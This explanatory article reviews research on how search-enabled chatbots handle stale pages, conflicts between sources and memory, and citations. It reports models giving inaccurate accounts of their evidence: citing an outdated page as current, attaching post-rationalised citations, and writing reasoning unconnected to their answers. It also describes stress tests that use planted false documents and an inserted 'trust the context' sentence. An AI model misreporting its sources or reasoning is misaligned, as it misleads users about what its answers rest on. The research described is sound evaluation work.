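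This comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because questions that attract such warnings may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. In a more direct test, the researchers added ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the collection the models searched. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the added documents ranked too low for the models to see many of them. Telling models that they could abstain raised it more, by 10 points, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

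To include the cost of searching, Xie and colleagues devised a measure called Tokens Per Correctness:

Tokens Per Correctness = Σ (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) ÷ number of correct responses

The sum runs over all the questions. For each one, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* is the number it reads, including retrieved text, and *s* is the number of searches. A lower value of the measure is better. Suppose a model answers two questions, each time writing 200 tokens, reading 2,000 and searching once. Each response adds 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 to the sum, so the measure is 1,200 if both responses are correct and 2,400 if only one is.

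Search doubled the nine models' average from 382 to 765. But the figure of 500 tokens per search seems far too low. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, so their measure makes searching look much cheaper than it was.

Additional searches also quickly become less useful. When the researchers raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from zero to three, its share of correct responses rose from 57.4% to 60.9%. A limit of 19 brought no further gain, but Tokens Per Correctness rose from about 4,700 to 9,100. In another test, they took correct responses from six models and removed the searches one at a time, starting from the last. The models had made 70.5% more searches than they needed to reach the same result. This measure counts a search as waste if it only confirmed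 a right answer, even though the model couldn't have known beforehand that it would and the user may have wanted a source.

### Looking for confirmation

A model's existing beliefs partly determine what it retrieves. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines search agents, which search repeatedly to answer hard questions, and traces where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

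The researchers then removed all the documents that supported the right answers but left the search tool working. Six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly without tools. With the search tool, they now averaged only 6.2%. The irrelevant results had apparently led them to abandon correct guesses. But a model that sensibly withheld a guess it couldn't confirm would also score badly, and the questions were far harder than one about a library's closing time.

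Opening a page doesn't guarantee fresh text either, because the service may give the model a stored copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four search services on 90 public pages. On Anthropic's service, the answer was out of date for 20 pages where a control answer matched the current page. The control failed on only 3 pages. For the other three services, the out-of-date answers did not clearly outnumber the control failures.

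### Answering from snippets

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examined what models do with search results that contain the right answer. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by any of the models' developers. Of these, 62 came from US drug labels, 52 from company finances, 47 from sports transfers, 43 from deaths of notable people, 13 from changes of senior company officers and 8 from reclassifications of chemicals. Each fact had an old value and a current one, so the researchers could recognise a stale answer. They also used about 120 unchanged facts as controls.

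In the live setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the company's own search tool. Luna was the only proprietary model in the study, and the researchers chose it to save money because it was the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so stronger models may do better. In the frozen setting, Luna and six configurations of open models worked from saved results. For each fact, a model got the same ten results whatever it searched for, and it could open the pages listed. If the page with the right answer had not ranked in the top ten, the researchers inserted it, so a model could always reach the answer.

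Some prompts asked a plain question, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Others gave a statement with the old or the new value and asked whether it was accurate, or asked for a quotation or a source. In the fact-sheet checks, the model had to find one outdated line among true ones.

In one of the live failures, Luna was given the date, August 8, 2026, and was asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none of them, and replied that the statement was accurate, citing paypal.com. But Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna had searched for support for the claim on a site that still carried an old article, and it presented that article as current evidence.

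Luna ran at least one search for every live prompt where it had the tool, but answered 53.6% of them from the snippets alone. With the frozen results, it did this only 9.9% of the time. The search setup therefore affects how much a model reads. Luna's live searches returned 23 results on average, compared with ten in the frozen setting, but the experiment doesn't isolate which difference between the setups mattered. Across the seven configurations in the frozen setting, the share of answers from snippets alone ranged from 2.6% to 76%.

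Answers from snippets went wrong more often. These are the pooled results for the frozen setting:

| How far the model read | Stale answers | Cited page contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 6.4% (62 of 962) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.6% (11 of 683) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% (8 of 632) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

Reading explains only part of this large difference. Qwen3-8B relied on snippets most and was also the least accurate model overall, so the table partly compares weaker models with stronger ones. The subject also matters. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sports were stale, compared with 2.1% of sports answers that cited an opened page.

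For the sports questions, 72% of the result lists had at least one snippet giving the player's current club and 70% had at least one giving the old club, so many lists must have contained both. A model that had learned the old club in training could then find a snippet that supported it. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new information only 8% of the time and never contained the old, so a model could hardly answer without opening a page.

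However, snippets are often enough. For comparison with built-in search, Kale ran a Google search for each question and gave the model a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results. Without opening any pages, the same four models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly, versus 61% to 71% with their own search tools.

Most of the answers in Walters and colleagues' study were right. When Luna answered plain questions in the live setting rather than abstaining, it gave the current value 93.5% of the time. The failures depended partly on the prompt. When Luna had given a stale answer live, models in the frozen setting gave one to the same prompt 13% of the time, compared with 5% for prompts that Luna had answered correctly.

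When a question asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of the 33 cases where the answer was stale, and in 6 of the 694 where it was current. An answer can't have come from a page that contradicts it, but a careful user who follows the link may find the right value. A user couldn't have corrected the PayPal reply this way, because the old article had the same information.

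These results don't necessarily conflict with Kale's finding that models seldom misuse good evidence. Kale's annotators assigned each failure to the earliest mistake that could explain it, so they might well have blamed the PayPal answer on its query. In the frozen setting, the query had no effect and the right page was always on the list, so failures to open or use that page account for more of the errors.

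The figures for Luna's live errors are probably lower than they would be in an ordinary chat. Most prompts required the reply to end with a fixed answer line, such as "accurate", "inaccurate" or "cannot verify", so that software could grade it. This seems to have made Luna less likely to accept false claims. In a check without search, adding this requirement reduced its acceptance of them by 17.5 percentage points.

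### Supplying the page and repeating the question

If unopened pages cause stale answers, putting the page in front of the model should help. Walters and colleagues tested this with 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. They compared three open models with no evidence, with the frozen list of results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page placed directly in the prompt. The numbers show how often each model accepted the outdated claim:

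| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search results, and it made no mistakes when the page was in the prompt. Its failures therefore seem to come entirely from not opening the page. Qwen still accepted the old club 8 times with the page in the prompt, so its failures also have some other cause.

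With no evidence, Qwen accepted the outdated claim only once, so the search results made it worse on this test. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that rejected or declined to verify every claim would get a perfect score. Still, search results that name the old club in several snippets can apparently lead a model to accept a claim it would otherwise have rejected.

A system can only place the right page in the prompt if it knows which page is right. Repeating the question is easier. By the time a model has searched and opened a few pages, thousands of words may separate the question from the start of the answer. Walters and colleagues took 157 fact-sheet checks that six configurations had failed and reran them with the full prompt repeated after each opened page. This corrected 41 (26%). The gains ranged from 1 of 22 for Gemma to 4 of 7 for Gemma with its reasoning mode on. The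 test covered only failures, so it didn't measure how many right answers the change would have made wrong.

### What happens inside the network

Some models gave the old answer even with the current page in their input, and Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to see what the page had changed. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, several dozen in these models, and the last layer determines the next token. A technique called the logit lens converts the numbers at an earlier layer to word scores as if that layer were the last, which roughly shows which words the model favours at that stage. The researchers also used a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, which gave broadly similar results.

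Their prompts contained a short fact sheet that named an athlete's old club, followed by a question about which club the athlete plays for. One version also included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. For each club they calculated

change in score = score with the page − score without the page

The footballer Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Qwen3-8B answered "Newcastle United" without the page and "Barcelona" with it. At a layer near the top, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96. Given the same page, gpt-oss-20b still answered "Newcastle United".

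The page usually had some effect even when the final answer was wrong. Across the failures, it raised the current club's score, though by less than in the successes. Successes and failures differed more in how the page affected the old club's score. In Gemma, for instance, the page lowered it by 21.19 on average when the model answered correctly, and by only 0.48 when it failed. In the failures of Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, the current club was ahead for part of the upper layers before the old one overtook it in the last few, whereas in Gemma's failures the old club was ahead throughout.

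So these models had not simply overlooked the page. The analysis doesn't show what kept the old club's score high, because the researchers measured the scores without altering the network to see whether the answer would change. Some of the evidence is also limited, with only 9 failures for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, all about sports transfers. The fact sheet named the old club, so the page conflicted with another statement in the input as well as with whatever the model remembered.

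## When the sources and the model's memory disagree

As the Berlin example showed, when the page and the model's memory agree, a right answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Researchers can tell only when the two disagree, which they call a knowledge conflict. To create one, they record what a model answers on its own, then give it a document with a different answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds of conflict. Sources can contradict each other, and a model's memory can contradict itself, as when the model gives a different answer to a reworded question.

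### From swapped names to convincing forgeries

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built conflicts by find and replace. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now had it declaring war on Taiwan. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, a model that relied on the passage would answer "Taiwan", and one that relied on memory would answer "Germany". The researchers summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

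memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

A model that gave the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times would score 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 0.25.

The models were small by today's standards. Those trained on questions typed into Google gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on questions about news articles gave it up to 75% of the time. Larger models gave it more often. Longpre and colleagues concluded that models relied too much on memory.

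However, some of the edited passages made little sense. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives an example in which "Heartbreak Hotel" replaced the name of the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, point out that a passage edited to make London the capital of the USA may still mention the Washington Monument. Disregarding such a passage may be a sign that the model understood it.

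They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. In one, ChatGPT called Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited a royal palace there as evidence. They also checked that the tested model held the opposing belief. They had the model write out the background to its own answer, then gave it that background to read and dropped the question if its answer changed.

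When given the edited passages, models still relied on memory. When given only a coherent false passage, they usually accepted it, 96% of the time according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which tries to reconcile the field's conflicting findings. But when given one passage for each answer, they tended to choose the answer that matched their memory. The same model can therefore follow a false source in one experiment and reject it in another, depending on which passages it is given.

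Checking what is in the model's memory has since become a standard step. *FIDES* (2026) started with about 12,000 candidate questions for each of three datasets and kept 8,000. The most common reason for rejecting a question was that the original answer was not firmly in the model's memory, so the document had nothing to conflict with.

### ClashEval

If the document in a test is always wrong, a model can get full marks by ignoring documents. So *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also includes cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. It has more than 1,200 questions in six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, people's names and places from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question without a document, with the original document, and with altered versions.

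The alterations ranged from subtle to ridiculous. For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the true number by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They made a slight, a significant and a comical change to each name, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

The two main measures cover opposite failures. Context bias is the chance that a model gives the document's answer when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right. Prior bias is the chance that the model answers from memory when the document is right and its memory is wrong.

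| Model | Copied a wrong document (context bias) | Kept a wrong memory (prior bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models repeated a wrong answer from a document far more often than they rejected a correct one. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the document is wrong and cases where it is right, so a program that copied every document would score 50%. Llama-3 scored exactly 50%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%.

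The further an altered value in a document was from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, GPT-4o without a document gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The correct maximum is 30 mg, and GPT-4o accepted it when given the original document. When the altered document said 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. But when it said 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, which is 50% above the true maximum, a dangerous but believable error.

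Wu, Wu and Zou also measured the model's confidence, as the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its unaided answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the domain. They then tried choosing whichever answer's probability ranked higher among others of its kind, unaided or document-based. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4%, but it also kept wrong answers from memory about four times as often.

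Adding four similar documents to the input made the models less likely to use the answer they were given, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o copied the wrong answer 38% of the time, down from 58%, and Claude Opus adopted the right one 78% of the time, down from 90%.

These rates don't apply to everyday searches, because the researchers planted errors at a much higher rate than they occur on the web, and all six models are now old. The answer key is also imperfect. It lists the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as about 49 seconds, but the best skaters take more than twelve minutes. GPT-4o lost a mark for accepting an "altered" time of just over eight minutes, even though that was closer to the real time.

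### Copying a falsehood over a right answer

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a worst case. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave it the most common misconception as the only retrieved text for each question. For the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the model would be given the claim that it does. It answered 15.0% of the questions correctly. The researchers did not ask the same questions without the text, so we don't know how many of the wrong answers would otherwise have been right.

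A second test, with 2,250 altered documents, does have that control. Gemini answered 44.7% of the questions correctly with no document, 63.0% with an altered one, and 84.9% with the original. The falsified documents lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points compared with the originals, but it still did better with them than with no document, probably because the changes often left other evidence for the right answer in place.

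The instructions were part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini to use the document but override it where it contradicted established facts, accuracy on the altered documents rose to 73.5%. It rose to 78.1% with a longer procedure, in which the model had to state the document's answer and its own, compare them, identify the claim behind any disagreement, and test that claim against established history or science before deciding. On the original documents, however, the longer procedure lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, because the model now disputed documents that were correct.

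The written reasoning did not always drive the answer. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that there was no conflict and that the context should be fully trusted, Gemini's accuracy under the procedure fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, although the procedure had slightly improved it too. A model's step-by-step account of how it weighed its sources can therefore resemble a post-rationalised citation, which is plausible but perhaps unconnected to how the model reached its answer. Gemini's drop is hard to interpret because the inserted sentence was partly an instruction, and the model may simply have followed it.

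### Why real documents give different rates

Search exists mainly to correct a model that is wrong or out of date, but most early experiments used false documents to mislead a model that was right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They took six existing sets of questions with genuine passages and kept only the questions where a model's answer from memory was wrong and contradicted the passage. They then showed the model the passage. One question asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873. The model answered malaria from memory, but the passage gave cholera.

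The three main models, all open models from 2023, kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. For the two models with full results in the paper, about 77% of answers changed to the right one and about 21% changed to a different wrong one. Misreading the passage was therefore a much bigger problem than keeping the original answer despite it.

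The gap between this and the 75% that Longpre and colleagues found has several likely causes. A real passage has no leftover clues pointing to another answer. The models are also different. And models probably have less confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a passage overrides the wrong ones more easily, as the *ClashEval* results on confidence would predict. In the comparable cases, where *ClashEval*'s documents were right, models kept a wrong answer from memory 4% to 7% of the time, which agrees well with Kortukov and colleagues. The amount of evidence also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment with 50 to 100 passages per question in which models fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time.

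Kortukov and colleagues gave each model a single passage that always contained the answer, which is easier to work from than a page of search results. The models were more likely to stick with a wrong answer from memory when that answer also appeared in the passage. For example, one passage about the Super Bowl named Coldplay as the half-time headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Asked for the main performer, the model had answered Beyoncé from memory, and it gave the same answer after reading the passage. In Llama 2's failures, its wrong answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, compared with 5% to 28% across all cases where its memory and the passage disagreed.

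To test whether the mention itself caused the model to keep its wrong answer, the researchers added that answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 kept from 0.4% to 12.0%. They call the effect parametric bias. It fits the finding by Xie, Zhang and colleagues that models answer from memory when the evidence is mixed. It also suggests that models keep wrong answers more often in live search than in this experiment, because the results for a fact that has changed often include pages with the old value, as the snippets about footballers' former clubs did.

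*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the sources and the model's memory do a lot of harm on tasks that draw on what the model knows, but little on tasks that need hardly any knowledge. Newer models can have this problem too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that relied on its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was also given a highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

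### When the user has a view as well

The user may also state a belief, such as "The library closes at 5 today, doesn't it?" when the council's page gives 4 pm. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense and school mathematics. They added statements attributed to the user, a document or both, and each statement was either right or wrong.

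They then estimated each source's influence, meaning how much a correct statement from it raised the odds of a right answer. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. For the Llama models, this preference came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, users had slightly more influence than documents.

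Preferring documents to users is sensible for most questions, though a user standing outside a locked library has better evidence that it is closed than the council's page can offer. It is more worrying that the models kept, on average, only 31% of their right answers when a document contradicted them, and 41% when a user did. They accepted about 90% of correct statements that contradicted a wrong answer. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the corrections but resists fewer than half of the errors. Depending on the source and the question set, 67% to 96% of the models fitted that description.

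The statements came with no real evidence, and a model can solve a school arithmetic problem itself, so it had no good reason to defer to them. But most of the models had to reply with a single letter, without working anything out first. The source labels also lost most of their effect once GPT-4o had reworded the statements to suit each question and sound natural.

Here too, making a model more resistant to changing its answers also made it accept fewer valid corrections. When the researchers trained one Qwen model on a mixture of true and false statements, it kept 67% of its right answers instead of 18%, but it accepted only 65% of valid corrections instead of 92%.

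### When the sources disagree with each other

A search often returns pages that contradict each other, whatever the model remembers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right response depends on why they disagree. They collected 458 questions with an average of about nine Google results each, and had trained annotators classify each set of results. The last column below gives the share of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, that handled the situation as the researchers wanted:

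| What the sources do | Example question | What the reply should do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without raising doubts | 78.4% |
| Answer different parts or senses of the question | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | 83.3% |
| Disagree in opinion or research findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the positions neutrally | 36.2% |
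| Include outdated pages | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Give the newest figure | 74.2% (with the next row) |
| Include false information | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source | |

The annotators found false information in only 5 of the 458 sets, compared with outdated pages in 62 and real differences of opinion or findings in 115. The researchers had chosen questions likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't represent ordinary searches, but they suggest that a chatbot will encounter outdated pages far more often than false ones.

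Models often gave one view or leaned heavily towards it when opinions differed, and they often hedged when there was no real dispute. One reply about the number of visitors to the International Space Station treated a figure of 258 from May 2022 and another source's "over 260" as a disagreement, when the number had just grown since then.

These failures hardly show up in the usual scores. With ordinary instructions, the models included the right answer 87% to 92% of the time, and the sources supported 90% to 98% of the sentences that made factual claims, but only 59% to 68% of the replies were of the right kind. One reply contradicted itself by giving the correct date for the start of the *Prison Break* season and then a false release date from another page. It cited a source for each date, and the sources supported both sentences.

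Models scored 24 points higher on average when the researchers told them which type of conflict they faced. When the models had to identify the type themselves, the best one was right 65.3% of the time. Models that used their own guess as a guide still gained about 9 points on average. Short snippets make the type harder to identify. For a question about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

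### When a chatbot should overrule its sources

These experiments all score some answers as right, but the right answer depends partly on what the user wants. *When Context Misleads* (2026) contrasts a user who asks what a policy document says with one who uses search results as evidence of what is true. If an employer's handbook gives the wrong date for a public holiday, the first user wants the handbook's date and the second wants the real one.

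*Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models under three sets of instructions about when to use documents and when to use memory. Under "context-exclusive" instructions, the model must answer only from the documents and otherwise reply that it doesn't know. Under "context-first" instructions, it uses the documents but may fall back on memory if they contain nothing relevant. Under "memory-first" instructions, it answers from memory and turns to the documents only when unsure. The documents agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Each model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly under at least one combination of instructions and documents.

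Forbidding the use of memory raised scores by up to 23 points when the documents differed from what the model knew, but lowered them by up to 17 points when the documents were ideal. In most of the sampled losses, the model replied that it didn't know, although the answer was in the text. The effect also depended on the model's maker. With conflicting documents, the rule raised the Qwen models' scores by nearly 20 points and lowered the Llama models' scores by up to 10.

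Most chatbot users give no such instructions, so the developer has to choose a default. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed default can be best everywhere. They award one point for a right answer, deduct one for a wrong answer and give zero for declining. An answer with probability *q* of being right therefore earns 2*q* − 1 points on average, so a model should answer whenever *q* is above one half. For example, it should give an answer with a 70% chance of being right, for an expected 0.4 points, a case that OpenAI's ranking of outcomes left open.

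Now let π be the share of documents that are right. Any fixed rule, such as "always follow the document", then earns

average score = π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

A chatbot that always copies the document scores +1 when the document is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average score is 2π − 1, where π is the share of documents that are right. That is 0.9 if 95% of documents are right and 0 if half are. Pham Van and Tran tested existing methods on questions paired with either correct or incorrect facts. With one Qwen model, the methods that followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 out of 100 when the facts were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were incorrect.

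A system that isn't tied to one rule can weigh each conflict separately. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the document is right and the memory wrong:

odds given the evidence = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

Suppose that when a council's timetable and a model's memory disagree, the timetable is right 19 times for every time the memory is. Suppose also that the model has a vivid memory of 5 pm, and that memories this vivid are three times as common when the memory is right as when the timetable is. The odds are still 19 ÷ 3, or about 6 to 1, in favour of the timetable. If the source were a joke in a forum instead, its odds before accounting for vividness might be even or worse, and an equally vivid memory would then be more likely to be right than the source.

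Some methods for adjusting a model's output rely on how much its predictions change when it is given sources. A large change shows that the sources conflict with the model's memory, but not which is right. When Pham Van and Tran gave a Llama model wrong facts, the change averaged 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. Their own system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points, but it needed the share of correct documents as an input, which a chatbot on the open web can only estimate.

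The case for deferring to sources rests largely on how often sources and memory are right. Outright falsehoods were rare in the Google results that Cattan and colleagues examined, and memory is weak on many of the questions that people need a search to answer. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory and 94% with the right document. Scepticism can also make answers worse. The checking procedure that Chen and colleagues tested gained about 15 points on altered documents but lost about 18 on sound ones, so at those rates it would help overall only if more than half of all documents were false. Users can also open a cited page and judge it for themselves, which nobody can do with a model's memory.

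One argument against deferring to sources is that some pages are absurd and the model's memory is more accurate. In 2024, Google's search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat a rock a day, faithfully repeating a forum joke and a satirical article. Deference also lets anyone who can get a page into the results influence the answers, and the 15% score on planted misconceptions suggests how much. A page can also be older than the model's memory, so deferring to it can replace a current fact with an outdated one.

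For facts that can change, such as opening hours, prices and officeholders, a model should generally follow its sources even when its memory confidently disagrees, because that memory may predate the change. Memory deserves more weight on facts that don't change, such as whether rocks are food, and when a source gives a barely plausible value, such as ten times the usual drug dose. Even then, the model should usually look for a second source before overruling the first.

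If the chatbot does overrule a page, it should tell the user. If it silently corrects a dose and links to the page with the wrong one, the reader is left with two numbers and no explanation. The chatbot doesn't need to mention the disagreement when it follows the page instead, because someone who asks when the library closes gains nothing from learning that the closing time in the model's memory was 5 pm.

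## Citations that do not support the answer

A chatbot's links are the only way for a user to see where its answer came from. Following them is the quickest way to catch a mistake, as long as each linked page supports the sentence that cites it. Often the page doesn't, although estimates of how often vary greatly.

### How citations get into an answer

A model can write citations along with the text. Each retrieved page has a label in the context window, and the model writes the label after a sentence just as it writes any other word. The software then turns the label into a link. The model can pick the wrong label, or put one after a sentence it wrote from memory.

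A system can also attach citations after the model has finished writing, using a separate search to find a page that resembles each sentence. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the search has no connection with how the model arrived at the sentence.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of adding citations to answers to ambiguous factual questions. In one test, ChatGPT read five passages and cited them as it wrote. In another, it answered from memory, and the system then added the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained similar shares of the expected facts, 40.4% in the first test and 38.3% in the second. But the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of the statements in the first test and only 26.7% in the second. A passage can share a sentence's subject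 and many of its words without supporting it.

Other systems, such as WebGPT and GopherCite, tie citations to exact quotations. The model can't invent the quotation, but its own sentence may still go beyond what the quotation supports.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured how well citations work with two fractions:

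citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the outside world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" treats each sentence as one statement and uses Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test, where *P* is the cited source and *s* is the statement, to decide whether the citations support it. Even "The Pope is Catholic" needs a citation under the paper's rules, because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

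Suppose the padded library reply has three sentences. The first, "Alder Road Library closes at 4 pm today", links to the council's timetable and to a local newspaper that prints the same hours. The second, "It opened in 1911 with money from a mill owner", links only to the timetable, which contains no history. The third, "It has a fine collection of maps", has no link. The citations support one of the three statements, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. Deleting the second sentence's link would raise precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged. Deleting the second and third sentences, which are unnecessary, would raise both to 100%.

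Sometimes a sentence needs two cited pages to support it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, which cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count towards precision.

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A reply that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall, but its precision would be terrible. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine them:

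F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The library reply scores 44%.

In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 questions to four products that answered with links. Trained annotators read the answers and the cited pages, and rated how useful each answer seemed:

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
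| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements, and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to. One answer, citing NASA, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first direct image of an exoplanet. The NASA page was instead about researchers using the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time.

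Of the four products, the one with the most precise citations was rated least useful, and the one with the least precise citations was rated most useful. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but it didn't answer the question. Four products are too few to establish that more precise citations generally go with less useful answers.

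Annotators needed about four minutes per answer, so Gao and colleagues automated the evaluation. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), has 3,000 questions and uses a network trained to classify whether one text implies another. For recall, the network tests whether all the passages cited for a sentence, taken together, imply it. For precision, a citation scores zero if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support it without that passage. Citations on an unsupported sentence also score zero.

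On questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", citations did not fully support about half of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote. Gao and colleagues also showed that citation scores can be gamed. A system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it got nearly perfect citation scores. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness as well. A 2025 survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted nine studies that had reused ALCE.

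### Citations that follow the wording

A model can score 100% on both measures with post-rationalised citations. For example, it might answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a page that supports the answer. To look for such citations, Wallat and colleagues altered the documents. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where a claim came from, adding irrelevant text to some other document shouldn't change the citation.

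Researchers tested Command R+, an open model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions that people had typed into Google, each with five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote answers with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase from an answer that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different passage. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase. A phrase pasted in without context is not evidence for the answer, so citing it suggests that the model was matching words.

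When the researchers pasted the phrase into a random passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). It cited the passage 57% of the time when they used one it had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% of the time when they used one it had already cited for something else. These rates cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

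Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, but the 57% is the share of one kind of doctored passage that Command R+ cited. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalised. It also comes from only one model, which the researchers ran in a compressed form on a single chip. Commercial chatbots may do better or worse.

The experiment also does not show where the answers came from. Command R+ could have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage, then added a citation to the doctored one because the words matched. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" also seems more relevant than a random passage, which may be why the rates differ so much. The experiment is good evidence that wording alone can lead the model to cite a passage, but weaker evidence that the model answered from memory.

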